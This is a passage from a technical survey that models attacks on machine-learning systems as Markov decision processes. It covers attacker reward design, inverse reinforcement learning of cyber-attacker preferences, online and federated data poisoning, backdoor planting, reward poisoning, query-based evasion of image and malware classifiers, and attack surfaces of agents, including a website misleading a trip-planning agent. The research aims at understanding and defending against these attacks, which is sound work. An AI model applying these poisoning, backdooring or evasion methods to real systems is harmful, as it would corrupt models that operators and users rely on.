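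A larger bonus can produce an attacker who never attacks. Suppose again that building carries no penalty, and that the attacker can abandon the surrogate and return to the start in one step. Vetrov and Podtopelny's models contain similar rollback moves. With a bonus of 4 for each completed surrogate, building one and attacking with it has a value of 11.20. Building and abandoning surrogates forever has a value of 13.79, which makes it the best policy under these rewards.

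Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a real case of this from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The analyst gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

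F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The change does not affect which policies are best, because the potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel. If an attack passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first addition contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, after one step of discounting, contains −γΦ(s₁). If all end states have a potential of zero, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever the attacker does. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so, as Klassen points out, a policy that was nearly best also remains nearly best.

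In the example, let the potential be 5 when the attacker has a surrogate and 0 otherwise. Completing the surrogate then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Abandoning it one step later loses 5, which is discounted to 4.5 and exactly cancels the gain, so the endless loop is worth nothing. An attacker who uses the surrogate and ends the attack also loses the 5, so the surrogate route is worth 7.57 from the start, as it was without the bonus.

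Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, any change that doesn't have this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the analyst knows more about the MDP. A particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular model. With a building cost of 2, for instance, a bonus of 1 would leave the direct route ahead. But the analyst has to solve the model to find that out, and the bonus was supposed to make solving it easier.

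Giving each bonus only once stops an attacker from looping, but it can still lead the attacker to choose the wrong route, since a single bonus of 2 was enough to change the best attack. The potentials of the end states also matter. If the goal has a potential of 5 and the blocked state has a potential of 0, the added rewards no longer cancel, and the effect is the same as raising the reward for success.

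Klassen suggests using an estimate of each state's value as its potential. If the estimate were exact, every state would have a value of zero under the new rewards, and a learning program would no longer have to look ahead. In one experiment he presents, an agent on a grid must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential depends on how many flags the agent has collected and on a rough estimate of the time needed for the whole journey. For an attack, the number of stages left and the usual time per stage would serve the same purpose.

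The theorem also implies that analysts who score rewards on a rating scale can change the best attack by adding the same amount to every reward, because an attack that ends sooner collects the extra amount fewer times. With a building cost of 2, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the value of the direct route to 9.09 and that of the surrogate route to 9.46, which makes the surrogate route the better one. A scale from 0 to 10 can give a different best attack from a scale of −5 to 5, even if the experts place every move at the same point on both. Rankings such as those by Vetrov and Podtopelny have this problem too, because they don't specify where zero is.

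### Inferring rewards from observed attacks

So far the analyst has chosen the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a record of what someone did and looks for a reward that would make this behaviour sensible.

Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to six attacks on ordinary computers from red-team exercises run for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Shinde and Doshi turned each computer's audit logs into a graph of which processes and files had affected one another. They then searched the graph for patterns that matched eight kinds of attacker action, such as gaining access, downloading a tool or deleting evidence. This reduced each attack to a sequence of 7 to 55 actions.

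Their reward is a weighted sum of six features: discoverability, attributability, sophistication, impact, evasion and duration. The task is to find the weights. One of their two methods assumes that the attacker chooses better actions more often, with the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. In the first case of the two-route example, an attacker with β = 1 would choose to build a surrogate about 76% of the time. The method searches for weights that make the recorded actions likely, while accounting for how plausible those weights seemed beforehand.

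The two methods ranked the features similarly, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94, although the lowest was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The rankings also largely matched the features that Shinde and Doshi listed for each attack from log analysis and after-action reports. This agreement is weak evidence that the method recovers attackers' preferences, because both methods used the same logs and the same six features, and the lists record the attackers' actions, from which their preferences must still be inferred.

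Attributability was in the top group for all six attacks, but this may not mean that every attacker liked leaving clues to their identity. Shinde and Doshi tie this feature to a single action, contacting the attacker's control server, which an attacker who operates remotely usually needs to do whether or not it leaves clues. The weight may therefore reflect how useful the server is for the rest of the attack. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

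With this method, an attacker's inability can also be mistaken for unwillingness. In one attack, the intruder got in, downloaded a tool and left without gaining administrator rights or deleting the tool. The method gave impact and evasion negative weights, which Shinde and Doshi count as a correct inference because the attacker did neither. However, an attacker who tried to gain those rights and failed would have wanted impact. Their MDP allows for failed attempts, but they identify the action in the logs by looking for a privileged process running an untrusted file, which a failed attempt might never produce.

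Better logs would only partly solve the problem of inferring an attacker's reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. Potential-based additions to the reward are one source of this ambiguity, because they leave behaviour unchanged. An observer who sees an attacker build a surrogate cannot tell whether the attacker values surrogates for their own sake or receives a reward for building one that is cancelled by an equal penalty for using it.

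Different rewards can also lead to the same attack because a decision depends only on the average reward of each action. A direct attack that earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 has an average reward of 3. An attacker who receives 3 for every direct attempt and 8 for every attempt with a surrogate, regardless of the outcome, would therefore behave like one who receives 10 only for success. The first might be a contractor paid by the attempt, and the second a thief. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about methods that assume better actions are more likely, which cannot distinguish between two rewards that lead to the same action probabilities.

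Skalse and colleagues note that the ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer. A defender can use any of them to simulate the same attacker against the same system, but may get a wrong answer when predicting what the attacker will do after the system changes. For example, two attackers in the table of four cases build a surrogate first, one because only the goal matters and the other because of the penalty for being blocked. If building became half as likely to succeed at each step, the attacker who cares only about the goal would still build, but the other would switch to attacking directly.

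According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer can determine the reward up to a constant if they know the best policy under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities. Defenders can't change an attacker's discount factor, but they may be able to compare the same group's attacks on systems with different protections. They would need to observe many attacks to learn the group's policy. They would also have to know that the same group was responsible, which Shinde and Doshi hope to establish from the inferred preferences.

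An analyst who misjudges the attacker's patience, γ, can also infer a penalty that doesn't exist. An attacker with γ = 0.5 and no penalty for building a surrogate will attack directly. An analyst who assumes that γ is 0.9 and that only building is penalised will conclude from the same behaviour that each building step carries a penalty of at least 1.16.

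## How is the poisoning of a learning system modelled?

An attacker who feeds false data to a system that keeps learning makes many small decisions, and the effect of each depends on what the system has already learned. Training under attack is therefore modelled as a separate MDP, whose state is the victim model's condition. The stage-by-stage models instead treat poisoning as a single action that works or fails.

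### Training as a decision process

In online learning, a model updates its parameters, θ, each time a new data item, z, arrives. If f is the update rule, the new parameters are f(θ, z). An attacker who replaces z with a different item, a, changes them to f(θ, a). Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into an MDP with the following parts:

| Part | In online poisoning |
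|---|---|
| State | The current parameters and the next clean item, (θ, z) |
| Action | The item a that the learner receives instead of z |
| Transition | The parameters become f(θ, a), and chance supplies the next clean item from a fixed distribution P |
| Cost | λ · (harm still missing) + (size of the change from z to a) |

The attacker minimises the expected discounted cost, which is equivalent to maximising a reward equal to its negative. The "harm still missing" can be the distance between θ and a model the attacker wants, or the model's error on examples that should trigger a backdoor. The weight λ sets the importance of harm relative to the size of the changes. Size only roughly measures the risk of discovery, as Russo and Proutiere argued for attacks on controllers.

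Wang and Chaudhuri had already studied the poisoning of online learners in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), but according to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker in that paper knows all the future data. Such an attacker can plan every change in advance. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the update rule but sees each item only when it arrives, so it needs a policy. They appear to be the first to fully formulate online poisoning as an MDP.

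### A two-step example

Suppose a learner keeps a single estimate, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each item it receives. It receives two items, both 0 unless the attacker changes them. The attacker wants the final estimate to be 1. Its total loss is the squared difference between the final estimate and 1, plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared changes to the items.

| Plan | Change to item 1 | Change to item 2 | Final estimate | Total loss |
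|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change the second item only | 0 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.286 |
| Plan both changes | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.242 |

The attacker can find the best plan by working backwards. If the estimate is x after the first item, the smallest possible remaining loss is (1 − x/2)² / 3.5. A first change of a₁ gives x = a₁/2, so the total loss is 0.1a₁² + (1 − a₁/4)² / 3.5, which is smallest at a₁ ≈ 0.61. This change adds about 0.037 to the loss but lowers the remaining loss from 0.286 to 0.206. The first change is half the size of the second because the second update halves the first item's influence.

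An attacker who minimises only the immediate loss would not change the first item, because doing so raises the loss now and lowers it only later. The damage also fades if clean items follow the attack, as the estimate falls from 0.76 to 0.38 and then to 0.19. An attacker who wants lasting harm therefore has to keep interfering.

Now suppose the second clean item is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the attacker sees it only when it arrives. The best first change is still 0.61, and the expected loss is about 0.314. Knowing the second item in advance would reduce the expected loss only to 0.303, because the attacker can already adapt the second change to the item that arrives.

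### Planning without knowing the data

A real model has too many possible parameter values to list every state in a table, and the attacker does not know P. Zhang and colleagues propose two approximate solutions, both of which estimate P from the data seen so far.

One method is to plan ahead repeatedly. The attacker draws a possible sequence of future items from the estimate, calculates the best changes for the next h items, makes only the first change, and plans again when the next item arrives. This method, called NLP after the nonlinear programming it uses, requires the formula for the update rule. The alternative is DDPG, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a neural network to choose the changes. Training takes place once, before the attack, and doesn't need the formula.

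They also proved a limit on what the attacker loses by planning with an estimate of P. If the estimate differs from P by at most ε (the total absolute difference in probability) and no step costs more than C, the loss is at most

γCε / (1 − γ)².

This compares the attacker with one who knows P but not the actual future items. For data drawn from a finite set, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed items.

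The limit is very loose at γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the experiments. No policy's total cost can exceed 100C, so a limit above 100C gives no information. With 100 distinct data items and 95% confidence, the limit falls below 100C only after about 1.4 million observations. The theorem shows that more data helps, but the evidence that a few hundred or a thousand items are enough comes from the experiments.

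In a test on artificial data, the victim sorted numbers into two clusters, whose true centres were −1 and 1. The attacker wanted the victim to place them at −3 and 3. Over 500 items, the discounted costs were as follows:

| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| DDPG | 1,267 |
| NLP | 1,265 |
| Knows all future items | 1,256 |

The NLP and DDPG attackers made large changes early to move the centres quickly, then small ones to hold them in place. The greedy attacker made small changes throughout and never got near the target.

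The pattern was similar on ten tasks with real data, five using logistic regression and five using clustering. NLP matched the attacker who knew the future on all seven tasks where it could plan 80 items ahead. On the other three, limited computing time reduced this to 20 items, and DDPG did better than NLP. In several logistic-regression tasks, the planners' cumulative costs rose above the greedy attacker's in the first 50 rounds, then fell much faster.

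The greedy attacker is a weak baseline, however. In the cost function printed for logistic regression, the harm depends on the parameters before the update, which the current change cannot affect, so an attacker who minimises only the current step's cost has no reason to change anything. The comparison with the attacker who knows the future is better evidence that planning works, although both victim models were simple and the attacker could alter every item.

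### Federated learning

Many attackers control only part of the training. In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to many devices, each device computes an update from its private data, and the server combines the updates. A malicious device can send a false update only in rounds when the server selects it.

*Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) models a group of malicious devices. The state consists of the shared model's parameters and the set of malicious devices selected in the current round. The action is the set of false updates they send. The reward is the rise in the shared model's loss, a measure of its errors, since the previous attack step. Rewards are not discounted, so they add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, and a temporary rise adds nothing to the total.

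The malicious devices don't know the other devices' data, but the attackers can infer something about it from successive versions of the shared model. They search for artificial examples that would have produced the observed changes in the model. They combine these with their own data to build a simulator of the whole system, and train a policy in it by reinforcement learning. They do all this during the real training, so the longer they take to learn about the data, the fewer rounds they have left to attack.

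A full update can contain a number for every parameter, so Li and colleagues reduced the action to three numbers. These set how far to search for a harmful update, how closely it should resemble an honest one, and how strongly to scale it. They also limited the policy's input to the parameters of the last hidden layer and the number of malicious devices selected. The next state still depends on the complete model, so the policy acts on incomplete information and may miss the best attack.

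In the main experiments, 20 of 100 devices were malicious, and the server selected 10 per round to train a shared model that classified handwritten digits. The server combined their updates using rules designed to resist bad ones. Under one rule, Krum, the model's accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Under a stronger rule, which limits the size of each update and then takes medians, accuracy fell to about 50% on average. The learned policy kept accuracy low. Earlier attacks that optimised one round at a time could also cause a sharp drop when the server happened to select five malicious devices together, but accuracy soon recovered.

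The attack still worked with 8 malicious devices but did little damage with 7. It also assumes that the attackers know the server's learning rate and combination rule. Learning about other devices' data mattered less, since the policy still cut accuracy to 20% or below in one test without it, compared with under 10% with it. Li and colleagues proved that the loss from a wrong estimate of the data grows in proportion to the error, but only for plain averaging, with every device taking part and a loss function that has a single minimum, so the proof doesn't cover the neural networks and resistant rules in their experiments.

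*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) applied the approach to backdoors. *POLAR* (2025) also trains a policy to plant a backdoor, but its action is to choose which layers of the neural network to replace with malicious versions. The reward depends on how often the backdoor works. *POLAR* first describes the state as the shared model's parameters, but its detailed definition includes the scores behind the previous choice of layers. If the policy receives only those scores, its input can be the same for two very different shared models, and the Markov assumption may fail.

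Devices that jointly train a reinforcement-learning agent send updates to its policy. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an attack that turns the combined update as far as possible from the direction it would take without the attack. The attack maximizes this deviation only for the current update, so it may not be the best attack over a whole training run.

Fixed defences are at a disadvantage against an attacker who trains against them. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) models the defender as a second decision-maker who learns to adjust several lightweight defences against simulated attackers of different types. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) describes a defence that is trained in advance and then adapted during real training, and reports strong results against model poisoning and backdoor attacks of uncertain type.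 A defence that withstands learned attacks could also withstand weaker ones, according to the 2023 paper. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because an attack that is weak against one defence may be strong against another, and a learned policy need not be the attacker's best response.

### Poisoned rewards

If the victim uses reinforcement learning, the attacker can falsify its rewards instead of altering its data, for example when a robot trains in an untrusted simulator. The victim faces its own MDP, and the attacker wants it to learn a target policy of the attacker's choice.

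Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, ask when an attacker can make a victim follow a target policy with little total change to its rewards. An attack meets this standard if, over T training episodes, the total absolute change in the rewards grows more slowly than T while the victim follows the target policy in nearly all episodes. The attacker alters rewards only when the victim departs from that policy, which a victim that learns well from the altered rewards will do less and less often. If it departs about √T times, for example, the attacker must intervene in 100 of the first 10,000 episodes but only 1,000 of the first million.

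Whether such rewards exist depends on how the victim represents its task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. Their test looks for false rewards r† that give the largest possible margin ε, subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q†(s, a) and r†(s, π†(s)) = r(s, π†(s)).

Here π† is the target policy and Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards. The conditions must hold at every stage, in every state that π† visits, and the inequality must hold for every other action a. The first condition makes the target action best. The second leaves that action's reward unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any rewards once the victim follows π†. A further condition limits the size of the weights behind the false rewards. An attack that requires little tampering exists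 if and only if the largest ε that satisfies these conditions is above zero.

The features of a task's actions can make an attack impossible when the victim fits a linear model. For example, a one-step task might have three actions, A, B and C, where the features of C are the average of those of A and B. The victim must then rate C at the average of its ratings for A and B, so no rewards the attacker shows it can make it rate C above both. If the victim instead kept a separate estimate for each action, the attacker could lower its estimates for A and B without affecting C, and only a limit on the size of the changes could prevent the attack.

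The experiments used three simulated control tasks, with targets such as making a running robot run backwards. A learning program produced approximate linear representations of each task. Judged by the victim's behaviour, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases that the test classified as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classified as robust. A defender who relied on a "robust" result would have been wrong in roughly one case in ten. Some training runs produced vulnerable representations of a task and others produced robust representations of the same task, so the result applies to a particular representation. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to the original task.

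For an attacker who doesn't know the environment, one proposal is a two-stage attack that first learns how to steer the victim. Its cost grows roughly as T^(3/4) under conditions that include enough exploration and a particular kind of learner. If the attack's own checks fail, a different attack may still work.

### Can rewards be measured?

Li and colleagues calculate the attacker's reward from the victim's loss, and *POLAR* derives it from the backdoor's success rate. Vetrov, Satsuta and Podtopelny likewise measure the damage from a poisoned dataset, but they combine it with measures of stealth. If the dataset passes the analyst's check, the attacker receives

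R = (1 − AUC) + β · [(1 − D) + (1 − JSD)] / 2

where AUC is the score of the model trained on the poisoned data. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how far the data's distributions have moved from those of the clean control set, from 0 to 1. To get D, the analyst trains a second model to tell the two datasets apart and rescales its AUC so that guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1. The weight β, also between 0 and 1, sets the importance of stealth.

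With 10% of the labels in the NSL-KDD network data changed, JSD was only 0.084, but the second model reached an AUC of 0.612, so D is 0.224. The poisoning had changed the data in ways that JSD alone barely reflected. The victim's AUC was 0.833, so the reward is 0.167 + 0.846β.

With clean data, the victim's AUC was 0.914, so the same formula gives a reward of 0.086 + β if the clean dataset is indistinguishable from the control set. For any β above about 0.53, the attacker would get a higher reward by submitting clean data than by poisoning 10% of it. Even at β = 0, the reward for clean data is 0.086 because the unpoisoned model is imperfect. If clean data always passes the check, it is the better choice whenever the poisoned data passes less than about 51% of the time.

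An analyst can correct this by setting β to zero and measuring damage as the fall in AUC from the clean model, a fall of 0.081 here. Stealth still affects the probability of passing the check, so including it in the reward as well counts it twice, unless the attacker has another reason to stay hidden, such as a later audit.

The measure of damage also has to match the attacker's goal. A backdoor that responds only to a trigger may barely change the AUC on ordinary data, so the analyst should measure its success on inputs that contain the trigger. Such experiments can establish how much harm each action does, but not how much the attacker would give up or risk to cause it. The weight λ in Zhang and colleagues' model has the same limitation as β, because someone has to choose it.

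The states in Vetrov and colleagues' model also describe only how strict the check is, while those in Zhang and colleagues' model describe only the learner and the next item. To model an attacker who submits several batches to a system that checks each one and keeps learning, an analyst would need to include both descriptions in the state. The damage from each batch would then depend on what the system had already learned, so measuring the reward once, on a freshly trained model, would not be enough.

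## How are attacks on a deployed model or agent modelled?

Once a model is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed, so the attacker changes its inputs. An attacker often alters an input, queries the deployed model and uses the output to choose the next change. Evasion is therefore itself a decision process whose state includes the altered input. The stage-by-stage models simplify it to one action with a single probability of success.

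### Evasion by repeated queries

*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who alters pictures so that a classifier mislabels them. The attacker has black-box access but can see the classifier's confidence in every label.

| Part | In evasion by queries |
|---|---|
| State | The current image, its correct label and the victim's confidence in each label |
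| Action | Small changes to a few of the numbers that make up the image |
| Transition | The victim classifies the changed image, and the attacker keeps the change only if it lowers the margin |
| Reward | The fall in the margin |

The margin is the victim's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label. If the victim gives the correct label 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the margin is 0.5. A change that brings these figures to 0.6 and 0.3 lowers the margin to 0.3 and earns a reward of 0.2. The attack succeeds when the victim mislabels the image and fails if the attacker runs out of steps, each of which uses one query.

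In the version called RL Max Loss, the total change to the image cannot exceed a limit, ε. RL Min Norm has no fixed limit, but its reward is

R = (fall in the margin) + c · (fall in the distance from the original image).

The distance usually grows during an attack, so the second term acts as a penalty. A larger c represents an attacker who cares more about keeping the change small.

Neither reward penalizes queries. With γ = 1, the rewards in RL Max Loss would add up to the initial margin minus the final margin, so success after 1,000 queries would give the same total reward as success after ten. Only the discount factor, 0.99 in the experiments, favors earlier success for this attacker. A fall in the margin after 100 queries counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

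The reward also gives credit for failed attacks. Suppose one method always removes 80% of the margin but never fools the victim, while another fools the victim half the time and otherwise leaves the margin unchanged. Without discounting, the first method earns more on average. An analyst can correct this by adding a large enough reward for success.

The state in this model leaves out the original image, although ε and the distance in RL Min Norm are both defined relative to it. Two attackers who reach the same altered image from different originals may therefore differ in how much more they can change it, which violates the Markov assumption. The effect is probably small, because a slightly altered image closely resembles the original.

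The state also leaves out rejected changes, so after a rejection the attacker is back in the same state. If the victim always gives the same answer to the same input, the attacker will reject the same change again, and a policy that always picks the same action in a given state would get stuck. Domico and colleagues train the attacker with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method whose policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the attacker can try a different change.

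### How much the attacker learned

Domico and colleagues used two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers), and attacked three neural networks on each. They trained each attacker for 1,200 policy updates, repeated the training with three random seeds, and kept separate images for testing.

During training, the success rate of RL Max Loss rose by an average of 8.7% against ViT-B/16, 9.3% against ResNet-50 and 13.2% against VGG-16. The average number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. The fall in queries is relative, but it's unclear from the paper whether the rise in success is relative or in percentage points. After training, RL Max Loss succeeded on about 61.5% of the training images against VGG-16, averaged over the two sets. It therefore started at about 54% if the rise is relative, or about 48% if it is in percentage points.

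These figures come from the paper's revised version. The first version reported a 19.4% rise in success and a 53.2% fall in the median number of queries, but it tested only ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and used a looser ε (0.5 instead of 0.3).

The main baseline was SquareAttack, a random search that adds square patches to an image and keeps those that help the attack. It also has access to the victim's confidence, and it had the same limit on changes as RL Max Loss. The table gives the results on the test images, with queries averaged over successful attacks.

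| Images and victim | Success, RL Max Loss | Success, SquareAttack | Queries, RL Max Loss | Queries, SquareAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% | 53% | 315 | 335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% | 61% | 259 | 350 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% | 31% | 332 | 344 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% | 48% | 285 | 263 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% | 48% | 255 | 273 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% | 29% | 344 | 262 |

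RL Max Loss succeeded more often in four of the six cases, but its average lead is only three percentage points, with almost the same number of queries. The paper's headline result of up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries comes from RL Min Norm against VGG-16 on SVHN. It succeeded on 65% of images, compared with 48% for SquareAttack, so the 17% is in percentage points. But RL Min Norm also changed these images more (0.42 on average, compared with 0.30), which may explain part of its lead.

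The query counts in the table also leave out training, when every step is a query. An attacker with only a few images to alter would therefore gain little from this method, and Domico and colleagues recommend it for sustained attacks. The trained attackers did about as well on new images as on the training images, but each faced the same victim in both cases. Domico and colleagues leave adaptation to a new victim to future work.

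The idea of learning from one image to the next is older. Around 2019, *AutoAttacker*, by Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen, formulated evasion as an MDP and trained an agent to alter handwritten digits. With the looser of two limits on the change, the victim model misclassified the image as a particular wrong digit (a targeted attack) in 44% of cases and as any wrong digit in 73.4%. With the stricter limit, the targeted success rate fell to 6%. The paper describes these results as preliminary. Successful targeted attacks took fewer than 20 queries on average, but that average excludes attempts that failed within the 100-step limit, so it mostly describes easy images.

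Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use a reward that, as printed, includes a positive constant divided by the size of the change to the image. If the weight on size is positive, this term grows without limit as the change shrinks, so the agent could earn more by barely altering the image than by fooling the victim model. They report that the estimated values could grow uncontrollably when this term was combined with a high discount factor.

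### Evading other kinds of model

Altered malware or network traffic has to keep working as well as look normal, whereas an altered picture only has to look normal. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) therefore penalizes changes that make the traffic less effective. Its MDP also sets a fixed limit on the number of steps, which restricts how far the traffic can move from its original form. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), the attacker tries to make a language model waste computing time on overlong answers and gets a reward only at the end of each attempt.

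If the victim returns only a label, the attacker cannot see the margin fall, so most changes bring no visible progress. In this case, *REPLICANT* (2026), which models attacks on malware detectors, has the attacker learn on a surrogate. To measure how much training against such attacks has strengthened a detector, it gives the attacker white-box access instead, because a low success rate might otherwise mean only that the attacker had too little information to find a remaining weakness.

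### Dividing a limited number of queries

Each query to a commercial model usually costs money, as *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) notes. An attacker who builds a surrogate has to divide the available queries between training it and attacking the victim. Training the surrogate for too long leaves few queries for attacks, while stopping too early causes many attacks to fail.

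*AMEBA* (Cazzaro, 2021) models the attacker's choice of query as a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the attacker can learn only by trying them. The attacker sees only labels and has two options for each query. A training query obtains the victim's label for another example to train the surrogate, and succeeds if the surrogate's accuracy rises in cross-validation, a test on labelled examples temporarily left out of its training. An attack query submits an input that already fools the surrogate, and succeeds if it also fools the victim.

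AMEBA chooses between them with Thompson sampling. It keeps a count of successes and failures for each option, starting both at 1. Before each query, it draws a random estimate of each option's success rate from a beta distribution defined by these counts, then takes the option with the higher estimate. After eight successes and two failures, the counts are 9 and 3, and the estimates average 0.75. Estimates for an option with few results vary widely, so the attacker still tries it occasionally.

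Cazzaro compared AMEBA with attackers who train first and then switch to attacking after a fixed number of queries. For each victim, the table shows the best fixed switching point that Cazzaro tested, which a real attacker would not know in advance. These results use the smaller of the two limits on changes to each input.

| Victim | Query budget | Evasions, best fixed switch | Evasions, AMEBA |
|---|---|---|---|
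| Spam filter (AdaBoost) | 1,000 | 234 | 390 |
| Wine classifier (AdaBoost) | 1,000 | 212 | 223 |
| RNA classifier (AdaBoost) | 1,000 | 287 | 419 |
| Digit classifier (Model A) | 3,000 | 927 | 1,111 |
| Digit classifier (Model C) | 3,000 | 1,337 | 2,176 |

Part of AMEBA's advantage comes from retrying inputs. If AMEBA cannot alter an input so that the surrogate misclassifies it, it puts the input back in a queue and tries again later, when the surrogate may have changed. Without this queue, AMEBA achieved 192 evasions of a random-forest spam filter, fewer than the 245 with the best fixed switch. Against a logistic-regression filter, AMEBA achieved 210 evasions without the queue, compared with 186 for the best fixed switch, and 326 with the queue.

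### When a bandit is enough

A bandit can be thought of as an MDP with a single state. It suits an attacker who chooses among several ready-made evasion methods, each with a constant success rate, as long as failed queries don't risk getting the attacker shut out. The attacker still has to learn the success rates, but trying one method doesn't change how well the others work later.

AMEBA doesn't fully meet this condition, because training the surrogate changes the success rate of later attacks. Cazzaro acknowledges that the two payoffs are not independent, although the bandit model assumes they are, and relies on the experiments to show that the method works anyway.

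An example shows what the bandit can miss. An attacker with a poor surrogate has ten queries and can use each one either to attack or to train the surrogate. Attacks succeed 20% of the time with a poor surrogate and 80% with a good one, and each training query has a 25% chance of making the surrogate good. Every evasion is worth 1, and there is no discounting. Working backwards from the last query shows that an attacker with a poor surrogate should train while at least three queries remain and attack with the last two. Once the surrogate is good, the attacker should always attack. This policy averages about 5.0 evasions, compared with 2 for attacking every time.

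If a bandit counted only evasions, training would always have a reward of zero. AMEBA avoids this by counting a successful training query as much as an evasion, so in the example training has an average reward of 0.25 and attacking 0.2. But if each training query had only a 15% chance of making the surrogate good, the bandit would come to favour attacking, even though training first would still be better, with about 3.8 evasions on average. Thompson sampling also doesn't account for how many queries remain, so it may use the last one for training, when no later attack can benefit.

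An analyst therefore needs a full MDP if an action changes how likely later ones are to succeed, or if the best choice depends on the remaining budget. The risk of detection can also justify one, for example if the victim blocks users who send too many similar queries. The analyst then has to estimate how quickly the surrogate improves, which AMEBA doesn't require.

Both approaches usually assume that the victim stays the same during the attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) studies a defence that adapts. It found that such a defence reduced attackers' success, but that attackers who adapted in turn could recover part of what they had lost. If an attacker's MDP treats a changing defence as fixed, its transition probabilities become outdated during the attack.

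### Victims that act over time

A deployed victim can also be an agent, such as a robot's controller, whose actions affect the situations it faces next. McMahan and colleagues identified four attack surfaces, or points where an attacker can interfere, for agents that use reinforcement learning.

| Attack surface | What the attacker changes | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's actual situation | The agent observes and acts in a different situation |
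| Observation | What the agent perceives | The agent may choose an action that doesn't suit its situation |
| Action | The action sent to the environment | The environment responds to an action the agent didn't choose |
| Reward | The reward the agent receives | The agent gets false feedback |

The malicious website that misled the trip planner in Gandhi and colleagues' test resembles an observation attack. But an outside attacker rarely sees the full state of a language-model agent, so modelling attacks on such agents usually requires the partially observable models discussed later.

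If the victim's policy π is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim and its environment as one larger system, which McMahan and colleagues call the meta-MDP. The attacker gets up to four moves in each of the victim's steps:

1. The attacker sees the state s and can replace it. The environment then produces an observation o.
2. The attacker can replace o with a false observation o†. The victim chooses action a with probability π(a | o†).
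3. The attacker can replace a. The environment then produces a reward r.
4. The attacker can replace r and receives a reward of its own. The environment moves to its next state.

The state of the meta-MDP records what has happened so far in the current step, growing from s to (s, o), (s, o, a) and then (s, o, a, r). The attacker doesn't need this record once the next step begins. The victim's policy determines the transition probabilities after the second move, just as the machine's normal behaviour did in Choi and colleagues' model of systems with several learned components.

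At each move, the attacker can choose only from a list of permitted replacements. For example, a false camera image might have to resemble the true one. The attacker has four moves for each of the victim's steps, so the discount factor per move is γ^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor for the victim's whole step. If γ is 0.9, the discount factor per move is about 0.974.

The attacker's reward is a function g(s, a, r). To cause general damage, the attacker can use g(s, a, r) = −r, which reverses the sign of the victim's reward. To make the victim follow a target policy π†, the attacker can use

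g(s, a, r) = 1 if a = π†(s), and 0 otherwise.

The first formula can overstate the damage if the attacker can falsify rewards, because r is the reward after falsification. An attacker could appear to cause great damage by reporting low rewards to a victim whose fixed policy ignores them, even though the victim would behave exactly as before. To measure actual harm, an analyst can rule out reward attacks or base g on the true reward. False rewards do more harm while the victim is still learning, as in the poisoning attacks described earlier.

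### How hard is it to find the best attack?

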